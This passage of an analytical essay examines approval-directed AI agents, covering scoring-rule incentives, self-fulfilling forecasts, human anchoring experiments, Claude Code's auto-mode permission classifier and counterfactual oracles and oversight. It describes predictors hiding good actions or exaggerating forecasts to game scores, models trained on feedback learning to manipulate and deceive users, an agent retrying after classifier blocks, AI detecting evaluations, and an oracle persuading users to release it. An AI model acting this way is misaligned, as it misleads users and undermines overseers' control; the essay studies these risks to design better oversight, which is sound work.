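Since the quadratic rule gives honest forecasts of 70% and 30% the same expected score, the predictor can expect a better score by hiding X whenever the assistant has some action that the joiner would approve less than 30% of the time. An assistant with an email account nearly always has one. The incentive to hide the best action is weakest when the joiner is almost certain to approve it. If X had a 98% chance of approval, the predictor would need an alternative with less than a 2% chance.

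According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, quadratic or otherwise, gives the right incentives if the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast. The usual theory of proper scoring fails because the forecasts determine which action's outcome is observed. Later work showed that a scoring rule can strictly incentivize honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

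*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who chooses both how to score a report for accuracy and how to act on it. The decision rule that serves her best also destroys the incentive to report honestly. The developers of an approval-directed agent are in a similar position, because they want it to always take the action with the highest predicted approval, but this leaves its forecasts for the actions it doesn't take untested.

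Ordinary supervised training wouldn't by itself teach the predictor to hide X, because a stored rating of Y doesn't push its forecast for X down. But a company that keeps whichever of several predictors has the lowest error on its own log can favour hiding X, just as it can favour exaggerated displays. The honest predictor has an expected squared error of 0.21 and the one that hides X has 0.0475, so the company keeps the second and the joiner gets limericks.

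### Paying the predictor in shares

A rule that treats approval and rejection differently can remove the incentive to hide X. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its results. The firm always follows the recommendation, then pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. They ask under which payment rules the expert does best by recommending the right action and forecasting its results honestly.

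Any such rule can reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected utility, meaning its average value to the firm. If the rule also paid for correctly forecasting another feature of the results, such as how variable they will be, the expert would gain by steering the firm towards actions with predictable results. In one example, the best action makes each of m outcomes equally likely, while another action is certain to produce one particular bad outcome. The quadratic rule pays an honest expert 1/m on average for recommending the first action and 1 for recommending the second.

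The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's project. Owning shares makes him want the project to go well, so he recommends the best action. If the firm offers shares at a range of prices, it can also tell from the number he buys what he thinks a share is worth.

For a joiner who approves or rejects, the firm's utility can be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, so the expected utility is her chance of approving. One suitable rule gives the predictor a point if she approves and deducts the squared error of its forecast. An honest forecast of p then has an expected score of p², which is 0.49 for X and 0.0025 for Y, so the predictor has an incentive to have the assistant send X. The same rule can be described as a market in shares that are each worth a point if she approves. A forecast of p means buying 2p shares, which raises the price from zero to p. A predictor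 that assigns approval a probability of 0.7 stops buying when the price reaches 0.7, which reveals that probability.

With star ratings, the restriction means the developers can incentivize an honest forecast of the average number of stars, but not of the chance that she gives only one. They also have no guarantee that the forecasts for actions the agent passes over are honest. The predictor can forecast 40% for the limerick instead of 5% without losing any reward, as long as X still has the highest forecast.

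Another drawback of giving the predictor one point for each approval, minus the squared error, is that the same rule gave it a reason to choose the 90% forecast over the 10% one for the very suggestible joiner. A predictor scored this way gains from the joiner's approval however it comes about. That does no harm if her ratings depend only on the action. But if a display or a delivery of oak can change her ratings, the bonus that stops the predictor from hiding good actions also rewards it for influencing her.

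### Low forecasts that nobody tests

The agent can stop taking good actions even when the predictor has no incentive to misreport. The agent takes only the actions with high forecasts, and the joiner rates only the actions taken, so the ratings correct forecasts that are too high but not those that are too low.

Suppose there are ten kinds of email that she would approve 70% of the time, and ten that she would approve 30% of the time. Leaving an email in drafts scores 0.5. The assistant sends three emails of each kind and uses the share she approved as its forecast for that kind. From then on, it sends a kind only while the forecast for that kind is above 0.5.

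For each good kind, there is a 21.6% chance that she approves at most one of the first three. So on average, the assistant abandons about two of the ten after those three, with a forecast of 33% or 0%, and it may drop more after later runs of bad luck. About two of the bad kinds start out equally lucky, but the assistant keeps sending those, and her rejections lower their forecasts until it stops. It eventually abandons all the bad kinds and some of the good ones.

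Retraining on the full log doesn't bring back the kinds of email the assistant has stopped sending, because the log contains no new ratings of them. A neural network might do better by generalising from similar emails that she likes, but it might also do worse by lowering its forecasts for similar kinds that the assistant has barely tried.

These low forecasts aren't self-fulfilling in the causal sense, because the joiner would still approve 70% of the abandoned emails if she saw them. But she never sees them, so the assistant gets no evidence that its forecasts are wrong. Checking the forecasts only for actions the assistant took would miss these errors.

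In Christiano's design, Hugh can rate actions that Arthur didn't take, so he can correct a forecast without waiting for Arthur to try the action. Trying low-rated actions at random would also test them, but Arthur would send some bad emails. Christiano also recommends that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur also asks when he wrongly thinks he knows.

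But the assistant also has to forecast approval for the action "consult Hugh". If its first few questions interrupted the joiner while she was sawing, it might forecast 0.2 for asking when the true figure is 0.8. It would then stop asking, so it wouldn't learn that she likes to be asked. To correct the forecast, she would have to notice that the questions had stopped and enter a rating without being prompted.

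### Whose decision theory the agent follows

A rating "given that the agent takes this action" can mean either the rating to expect on learning that the agent took the action or the rating that taking the action would cause. The two can differ when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the closed box or both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Agents who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and agents who take both get $101,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The money is already in place, and taking both boxes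 yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, so it recommends taking both.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines how an approval-directed agent acts in such problems. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and rates each action by its expected utility, calculated with either causal or evidential decision theory. The agent then uses one of these theories to choose the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer's theory and the agent's may recommend different actions.

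If the overseer sees the money before she rates the action, the agent's choice depends on its decision theory. Her rating is based only on the payoff, since she learns nothing further from the action. An agent that seeks a high rating therefore chooses as it would if it sought the money. It takes one box if it follows evidential decision theory and both boxes if it follows causal decision theory.

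If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, her decision theory determines which action she rates higher. An evidential overseer rates taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. A causal overseer rates taking both $1,000 higher than taking one. With either overseer, the action determines the rating, so evidential and causal agents both choose the action with the higher rating.

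Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgment to govern such choices must have her assign the rating before she makes new observations of the world. This makes the rating less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the action and the world, the designers have to align her decision theory and the agent's. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that has already formed its model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes real learning algorithms. He expects the issue to become practical because software often runs in many copies. Two copies of an assistant that negotiate with each other could each predict the other.

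Changing the agent's decision theory wouldn't help with the oak. The order causes the delivery, and the delivery causes the joiner's rating of 0.9, so evidential and causal agents both expect that rating and place the order. Oesterheld's condition does help, because the joiner's rating is 0.3 if she gives it before observing anything new.

Oesterheld notes in a footnote that Christiano, judging from one of his comments, considers it crucial that the overseer looks only at the action and never observes its consequences. The Arbital post nevertheless includes "the benefit of hindsight" in what the hypothetical Hugh may use. The two are compatible if Hugh's hindsight excludes whatever the action changed. Under this restriction, the joiner could judge an order using next month's oak price, which a small order wouldn't change, but not by seeing the oak in her workshop, which depends on the order.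 In Newcomb's problem, though, even this restricted hindsight would make the choice depend on the agent's own decision theory again. The action doesn't change what is in the closed box, so the overseer could know the contents and work out the payoff.

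## Evidence that AI output changes human ratings

Most of the problems described so far arise only if a rater's answer changes with what the assistant displays or does. Researchers have measured fairly directly how much ratings shift when the displayed forecast changes, but the evidence on actions that change the rater is less direct.

### Star ratings with a prediction on display

Like an approval predictor, a recommender system forecasts a person's own rating, such as how many stars they will give a film or programme. Cosley and colleagues found in 2003 that when people re-rated films, their ratings moved towards a displayed prediction that the researchers had shifted by one star. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the same happens when people rate something they have just watched.

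The researchers analysed ratings from 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw a message with the rating the system supposedly expected them to give, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. They had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. People who saw 1.5 before the episode gave it 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw 4.5 gave it 3.48. The 29 people who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

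In a second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender predicted how each person would rate a show they hadn't seen. The researchers displayed the prediction unchanged, raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars, or showed no prediction. In each comparison below, the low and high displays were three stars apart, so dividing the gap in average ratings by three gives a rough slope for f.

| What people saw | People | Gap in average rating | Rough slope |
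|---|---|---|---|
| Invented prediction, before the episode | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Invented prediction, after the episode | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Invented prediction from a system "in its early stages" | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Real prediction, raised or lowered | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The conversion assumes that ratings change roughly linearly with the displayed prediction. A third experiment, in which 61 people rated jokes beside predictions shifted up or down by as much as 1.5 stars, supports this on average. The slopes are also imprecise. From sampling error alone, the first could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.40. They are also averages, so some people may have responded much more strongly and others not at all.

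A slope near 0.2 is well below 1, so only one public forecast would have been correct for these viewers. The straight line through the first pair of averages puts that forecast at 3.17 stars, almost the same as the 3.22 that people gave without a prediction. In the second experiment, displaying the recommender's unaltered prediction likewise did not change ratings. Displaying an honest prediction would therefore have done these raters little harm.

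A predictor that maximises its score could still gain by exaggerating. Suppose the joiner's chance of approving a draft rose by 0.23 percentage points for each percentage point added to the displayed forecast. This is a further assumption, because a yes-or-no answer isn't a star rating. If the honest forecast were 70%, the predictor would maximise its score under the quadratic rule by displaying about 79%, and the joiner would then approve about 72% of the drafts.

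The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers told people that the system was still in development. People seem to discount a number they have little reason to trust. Predictions from an assistant with a reputation for accuracy might therefore change ratings more than predictions from a new one.

Such influence is hard to remove afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correction by algorithm "very problematic", most likely because the effect differs so much between users and between items. It recommends preventing the bias when people enter their ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of how well people forecast their own film ratings, avoids the problem in one check by using members of a film site who had rated a film and later reported that they hadn't seen it. Their guess about how much they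 would like the film came after their rating, so it couldn't have influenced it. A company could test an approval predictor in a similar way, on ratings that the joiner gave before the predictor displayed anything, as long as her standards hadn't changed since.

### Checking a model's suggestions

Many companies save time by having a model label texts and asking people to check the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators to measure how much seeing a model's suggested labels changes people's answers. In the main task, people read 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and picked the themes that applied from a list of 20. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

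When annotators did not see GPT-4's picks, the majorities chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other groups saw the picks, the majorities chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented the picks. The number of quotations given the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

These figures give only a rough slope, because a suggested theme isn't a probability. If we treat a suggestion as a forecast of 100% and an empty display as an honest forecast of 40%, the slope for the majority's verdict is about 0.7 to 0.8. The slope for a single annotator could be lower, because majority voting can amplify a shift in opinion. For example, if five reviewers judge a draft independently and each has a 50% chance of approving it, raising each reviewer's chance by one percentage point raises the chance of majority approval by almost two points.

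A panel can therefore have several correct forecasts even if no member would have more than one individually. Suppose the assistant displays the probability p that a panel of five will approve a draft, and each reviewer then approves with probability 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5). Only a forecast of 50% would be correct for a single reviewer, but forecasts of about 15%, 50% and 85% would all be correct for the majority verdict. The slope of 0.6 is invented, but it is less than three times the highest estimate from the television experiments.

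Models also looked more accurate than they were when they were scored against labels from people who had seen their suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model proposes wrong labels or misses right ones. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels people chose when they could see GPT-4's suggestions.

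The annotators appear to have kept reading, because they failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, and they didn't work faster. They also reported feeling more confident.

### When people follow a wrong verdict

Moving towards a model's answer can make a rater more accurate, because the model is sometimes right when the rater is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated helpful from harmful influence with a task that had known answers. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence and was less accurate than people.

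Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or none of it. When the verdict was right, people who saw it with its reasoning judged 84–86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect.

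People who saw only search results and quotations from sources did better than unaided people where the fact-checker was right (79.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided). In a later round, the raters had more practice, which had improved their unaided judgment. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall.

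This suggests showing the joiner the customer's message and the timber yard's delivery date, but not the predicted approval. She can judge the email against the date. A forecast of her approval may show her how she judged similar emails before, but it adds nothing about this email that she couldn't get from the evidence behind the forecast.

The design of the form also affects ratings. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 annotators each check ten supposedly AI-generated figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Annotators rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct one. A reject button that opens a comment box could likewise raise the joiner's approval rate, because it makes rejecting more work.

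People who had expressed a favourable attitude to AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate annotators. The result for the first three figures is some evidence against the idea that raters quickly learn how far to trust a predictor, although three examples give them very little to learn from. Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed the answers.

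A model that replaces the human rater may also be influenced by the forecast. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model graded answers from 0 to 5 after seeing an earlier score that the researchers had drawn at random. It concludes that seeing such scores makes the model's grades less independent.

### Training on approval

Evidence for the execution route, where the agent's action changes the rater or what she sees, comes mostly from models that developers trained to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned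 to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

The 2% result shows how an average slope can mislead. If one rater in fifty followed every forecast completely and the others ignored them all, the average slope would be 0.02. A company that measured only the average would conclude that its forecasts had almost no influence, yet an agent that could recognise the suggestible raters could get almost any rating from them by forecasting it.

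In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect reward in place of human judgment. The models learned to persuade evaluators even when the output was wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this was partly because the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

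In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators reacted to the wording of the answer. They could have given the same mistaken rating whatever the model forecast, so the response function could still be flat. The experiment by Williams and Carroll comes closer to the execution route, because the models changed how a user felt before she gave feedback. But reinforcement learning rewarded those models for the ratings they caused, and defenders of approval direction want to avoid that kind of training. The result doesn't refute their defence, but it shows that manipulation can produce high ratings, and a predictor fitted to such ratings would learn to forecast high approval for manipulation.

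Both papers date from 2024 and one of them used simulated users, so neither can tell how often current models manipulate real people.

None of these experiments tested an agent that forecasts people's approval of its own actions and changes that approval by forecasting it. In the television experiments, viewers saw a forecast of their own rating, but no agent used it to choose actions. The annotators saw a model's assessment of a text, not a forecast of what they would say. The models trained on feedback acted and changed ratings, but the researchers didn't measure how an explicit forecast affected those ratings. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid little attention to the ethical problems of self-fulfilling predictions, and call on them to investigate.

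### Coding agents that judge their own permissions

Some coding agents already use a model's judgment in place of a user's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode a second model, called the classifier, decides whether a risky action may go ahead. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

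According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that people approve without reading. To test whether they do, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

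If the fall was due to fatigue, the agent's earlier requests changed how people rated its later ones. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, and the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been less careful from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

The testers' answers show why a developer might not want to forecast the recorded approval. In ordinary use, a predictor that always forecast "approve" would be right about 97% of the time. For the dangerous commands in the test, an accurate predictor would have forecast an 86% chance of approval, so an agent that ran whatever its users were likely to approve would have run them.

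*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's classifier as a substitute for a human approver. Anthropic gave a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, written instructions to decide whether the user had authorised an action, rather than training it to predict clicks. The instructions came with more than twenty rules about what to block. A vague request such as "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The classifier decides before the action runs, so a pleasing result can't make its verdict more favourable.

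Anthropic reports the following error rates for the classifier:

- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.
- It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or done earlier as consent. In the later test with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

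These are the developer's own figures, and the result depends heavily on which cases are tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, where auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many risky changes were made through file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check.

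Anthropic also found that the classifier could be sensitive to the agent's account of itself. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs before the classifier reads a session, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When both were included, the classifier did worse on the unauthorised actions. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the agent's framing influenced the decision. Removing the messages gives the agent less opportunity to influence the verdict, but the agent can still learn from the verdict. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way, in effect searching briefly for an action that the classifier will approve.

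The classifier's verdicts also affect which actions people judge. Actions it allows run without a prompt, and the decision goes back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses the classifier's verdicts as labels for later versions. Even if it doesn't, the verdicts could influence the labels it does use. Anthropic collected its 52 unauthorised actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default for the company's own use of Claude Code, so employees have fewer chances to refuse actions. A command that the classifier wrongly allows will probably enter a future test set only after someone notices what it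 did.

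## Counterfactual oracles and counterfactual oversight

When an agent acts on its own forecasts, it influences which of its actions people judge and what they know when they judge them. Two designs use random selection to remove part of that influence. A counterfactual oracle learns only from a few randomly chosen questions whose answers nobody reads. Counterfactual oversight trains an agent only on a few randomly chosen decisions that a person reviews.

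### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the first design for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assumed that such a system is far more intelligent than its users and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade them to release it. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to give that persuasive answer, but also its reason to give a useful one. Their design therefore keeps the oracle running, and scores it, only when the answer stays hidden.

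1. A user asks about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure event, E, and has a small probability, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S.

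The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle can't change the first factor, as long as it can't influence the random device. If S is minus the squared error, the second factor is minus the sum of two terms:

E[(F − o)² | E] = (o − E[F | E])² + Var(F | E).

The assistant that displayed 85% to the mildly suggestible joiner accepted a larger first term (its own error) to shrink the second (the unpredictability of the outcome). The oracle can't reduce the second term this way, because after an erasure nobody has read o. F then has the same distribution whatever o was, so the second term is constant. The best answer makes the first term zero by setting o = E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

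In the scored cases, the response function is flat. The oracle gains nothing from an answer that would persuade the users to release it, because its reward is zero whenever they read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the second copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first, which is the actual world.

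An assistant that displays approval forecasts could use the same lottery. Suppose the joiner's assistant hides its forecast for a random 5% of drafts and trains only on her ratings of those. The very suggestible joiner approves 70% of drafts when she sees no forecast, so the forecast moves to 70% from any starting point. Retraining on all her ratings took it to 90% or 10%. The lottery also removes the advantage that exaggeration had in the contest between predictors, because a hidden forecast can't influence the rating used to score it.

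The erasure probability affects how fast the oracle learns, but not which answer is best. At 1%, the oracle gets one score per hundred questions on average. Someone also has to be able to score the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure.

### Profits that follow the forecast

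Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 neurons) that had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company makes 0.7 times (26 − i) plus 0.6 times the forecast.

For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, this gives:

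| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if it is public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

The counterfactual forecast is 6, but announcing it produces a profit of 7.8. The only forecast that stays correct once public is the fixed point, 10.5, so a network that learned from public forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5.

The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, and its squared error in those cases fell to zero. The error stayed well above zero when the forecast was public, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. Once it has learned those profits, each company with a public forecast earns 30% more than predicted, which gives a squared error of about 19 when averaged equally over the 26 companies.

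The experiment confirms which answer the training converges to. It can't show whether the design would restrain a system that could manipulate its users, because a network that outputs one number about a toy economy can't manipulate them.

### Reviewing a random few decisions

Christiano's counterfactual oversight applies the lottery to human judgment. Whenever an agent needs feedback on a decision, it forecasts what a human reviewer would say if consulted. It acts on this forecast even when the reviewer is consulted, which happens at random with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. In those cases, she gets the relevant context and gives her verdict, possibly long after the decision.

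This scheme needs very little human attention, so each review can be long and careful, and a committee could do it instead of one person. Christiano even considers using a whole democracy as the reviewer. He adds that any failure of such a system is either a failure to predict the reviewer or a failure that would also have happened under real human oversight.

If each decision has a 0.001% chance of being labelled, a million decisions produce ten labels on average. An assistant that handled thirty emails a day for one joiner would get a label about once every nine years. Assistants for ten thousand joiners, each making a hundred decisions a day, would average ten labels a day in total, and Christiano suggests sharing labels across similar systems. That works less well if the joiners want different things. He also expects a capable predictor to learn from other evidence. If someone says "please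 be careful with those boxes", it can infer that she would object to a plan that drops them, without seeing her review one. A weaker system would have to consult people more often.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains both designs as one training procedure. An erasure means that the current case was randomly selected for training. The system learns continuously from such cases by comparing its output with a label that the output didn't influence. The people who produce the label may see the question but not the system's answer. The method doesn't need an oracle that pursues rewards. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) concludes that a plain sequence predictor can be used instead.

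If decisions are selected for review at random, and the selection is unpredictable and made only after the agent has committed itself, the agent can't treat reviewed cases differently from the rest. The reviewed decisions are then a fair sample of all its decisions, so the expected error rate is the same in both. This would fail if reviews came only on Mondays, or only when a decision looked risky, because the agent could learn to behave well only in those cases. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

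But the guarantee concerns averages, and it is loose when there are few labels. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its decisions, there is a 60% chance that ten reviews won't include one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 reviews without a serious mistake. If it reviews 0.001% of decisions, that takes 30 million decisions, of which nearly 300,000 could still be seriously wrong. At that review rate, a single disastrous decision would almost certainly go unreviewed.

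Random review alone also doesn't correct low forecasts. In one of Christiano's versions, the reviewer scores the action the agent chose, so however often she reviews, she never sees the kinds of email the agent has wrongly stopped sending. The predictor that got the limerick sent by forecasting a 0% chance of approval for the better email would also keep its advantage.

A designer can fix both problems by randomly choosing which action to review, as well as whether to review. Suppose the joiner reviews one of the two emails, chosen with equal probability regardless of which one the assistant wants to send. Honest forecasts of 70% and 5% then have an expected quadratic score of 0.74. Forecasting 0% for the better email lowers this to 0.25, because she now sometimes reads that email and usually approves it. The assistant can still always send the email with the higher forecast, since its score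 no longer depends on which one it sends.

### What the reviewer still reads

Both designs use the coin in the same way. The company scores a counterfactual oracle when nobody reads its output, but it scores an approval predictor when a reviewer reads the proposed action, because the reviewer can't rate an action without knowing what it is.

An approval-directed agent has two outputs, a forecast p and an action a. Hiding the forecast from the reviewer makes her expected rating independent of p:

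E[rating | review, a, p] = r(a).

This prevents the forecast from influencing approval by being displayed, so each action has only one correct forecast. But r(a) still depends on the action, and the agent looks for the action that maximizes it.

Suppose the assistant can send a customer either a plain reply or a charming one that promises too much. The joiner would rate the plain reply 0.6, both in a review and after a week's thought. She would rate the charming reply 0.75 in a review, because it charms her, but 0.5 after a week's thought. The assistant correctly forecasts 0.75 and sends the charming reply. More reviews would only confirm the forecast. The forecast is not self-fulfilling, but the joiner is no better protected from the reply's influence than an oracle's users would be if its answer were scored after they read it.

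Christiano's remedy is to give the reviewer AI assistants that look for faults in the proposal. He distinguishes attacks that a good rebuttal can undo, such as deception, from those it can't, such as a threat or a message that takes over the reviewer's computer and registers approval before she has consulted anyone. He is unsure how well the remedy would work once AI systems are much more intelligent than their users. Evidence that models trained for approval learn to persuade evaluators of wrong answers suggests that at least the milder attacks, those a rebuttal can undo, should be taken seriously.

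Hiding the number may not completely hide the forecast, either. If the joiner knows that the assistant proposes only what it expects her to approve, she can infer from receiving a draft that it expects her approval, and a hesitant reviewer might defer to that. Mixing in randomly chosen drafts, as above, would help too, because she could no longer tell whether the assistant had chosen the draft she was reviewing.

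### Review before and after the action

Christiano's description allows the verdict to come long after the decision and doesn't specify what the reviewer knows by then. That knowledge determines what the assistant does in the case of the joiner, who was glad to have the oak once it had arrived.

| Reviewer and timing | Rating for ordering unasked | Rating for asking first | What the assistant does |
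|---|---|---|---|
| The joiner, before any order | 0.3 | 0.8 | Asks |
| The joiner, after delivery | 0.9 | 0.8 | Orders |
| A colleague with her standards, after delivery, who sees only the original proposal | 0.3 | 0.8 | Asks |

Random selection makes the forecasts accurate in all three rows. In the second row, however, the assistant's own order produced the verdict it forecasts, because every order the joiner reviews has already brought her some oak. Counterfactual oversight therefore closes the execution route only if the reviewer judges without the results. The joiner's early review and the colleague's late review both meet this condition, but the colleague's also lets the assistant act without waiting.

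Dai lists a hostile takeover of the training signal among the problems that counterfactual oracles don't solve, and in general that seems right. But when the takeover depends on the action under review, a review before the action comes in time to stop it, as with the stranger who wanted the password to the joiner's rating log.

Earlier actions still matter. The coin holds back only one decision in 100,000, and the other 99,999 go ahead. If a month of kept promises has made the joiner more lenient, that affects every review she gives, including those she gives before anything happens. Oracles have the same weakness, because the people who never see today's answer have read last month's. In both designs, the response doesn't depend on the forecast within a single case, but over many cases people can still adapt to the system, which then learns from their changed responses.

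### A forecast about a different world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer, which assumes nobody will read it, describes the wrong world as soon as someone does. People who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer, so the assumption is false from the start. For example, an investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 and then sees a profit of 7.8 has some reason to complain.

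Sometimes the reader needs to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) mentions questions about future risks, where people want the forecast to be self-defeating. If an oracle warns the joiner that her timber will be late, she can ring the yard, and she won't mind if the warning turns out false.

Heitzig's objection mostly doesn't apply to an approval-directed agent, because the agent has to predict what a reviewer would say about each action, not what anyone will say when there is no review. The agent can still choose the wrong action when an action's value depends on whether someone is looking. Suppose the assistant could flag a doubtful email for the joiner. In a review she is already reading the email, so a flag seems pointless and she rates it 0.3. If nobody were reading it, she would want the flag and rate it 0.8. An assistant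 that forecasts her reviews would stop flagging emails when nobody is reading them, which is when flags are useful. To prevent this, she has to rate each action as if nobody had asked her to review it.

Heitzig proposes forecasting the world in which people do read the answer, and handling multiple fixed points by answering with a set of probabilities. If the reader narrows this set to any smaller one and acts on that, the resulting probability must still lie in the original set. Every value in the set must also be one that some such reading would bring about. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists, so the oracle never has to choose between possible answers.

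Under a mild condition on how people react, the answer to a simple question is an interval. It runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the very suggestible joiner, that is 70% to 90%. The interval omits 10% and 60%, though either would be correct if displayed. Heitzig also gives a wider version that includes every fixed point, which for this joiner would cover at least 10% to 90%. An interval that wide is of little use to an assistant choosing between two emails. The assistant would need a rule for comparing overlapping intervals, and whoever wrote the rule would be making the choice that reporting an interval was meant to avoid.

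### Erasing the answer only in the model

When an oracle really erases some of its answers, users lose information they asked for. In Holtman's variant, users see every answer, and the erasure happens only in the oracle's planning. The oracle learns a model of the real world from its observations, then makes an edited copy, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and shows that answer to people in the real world.

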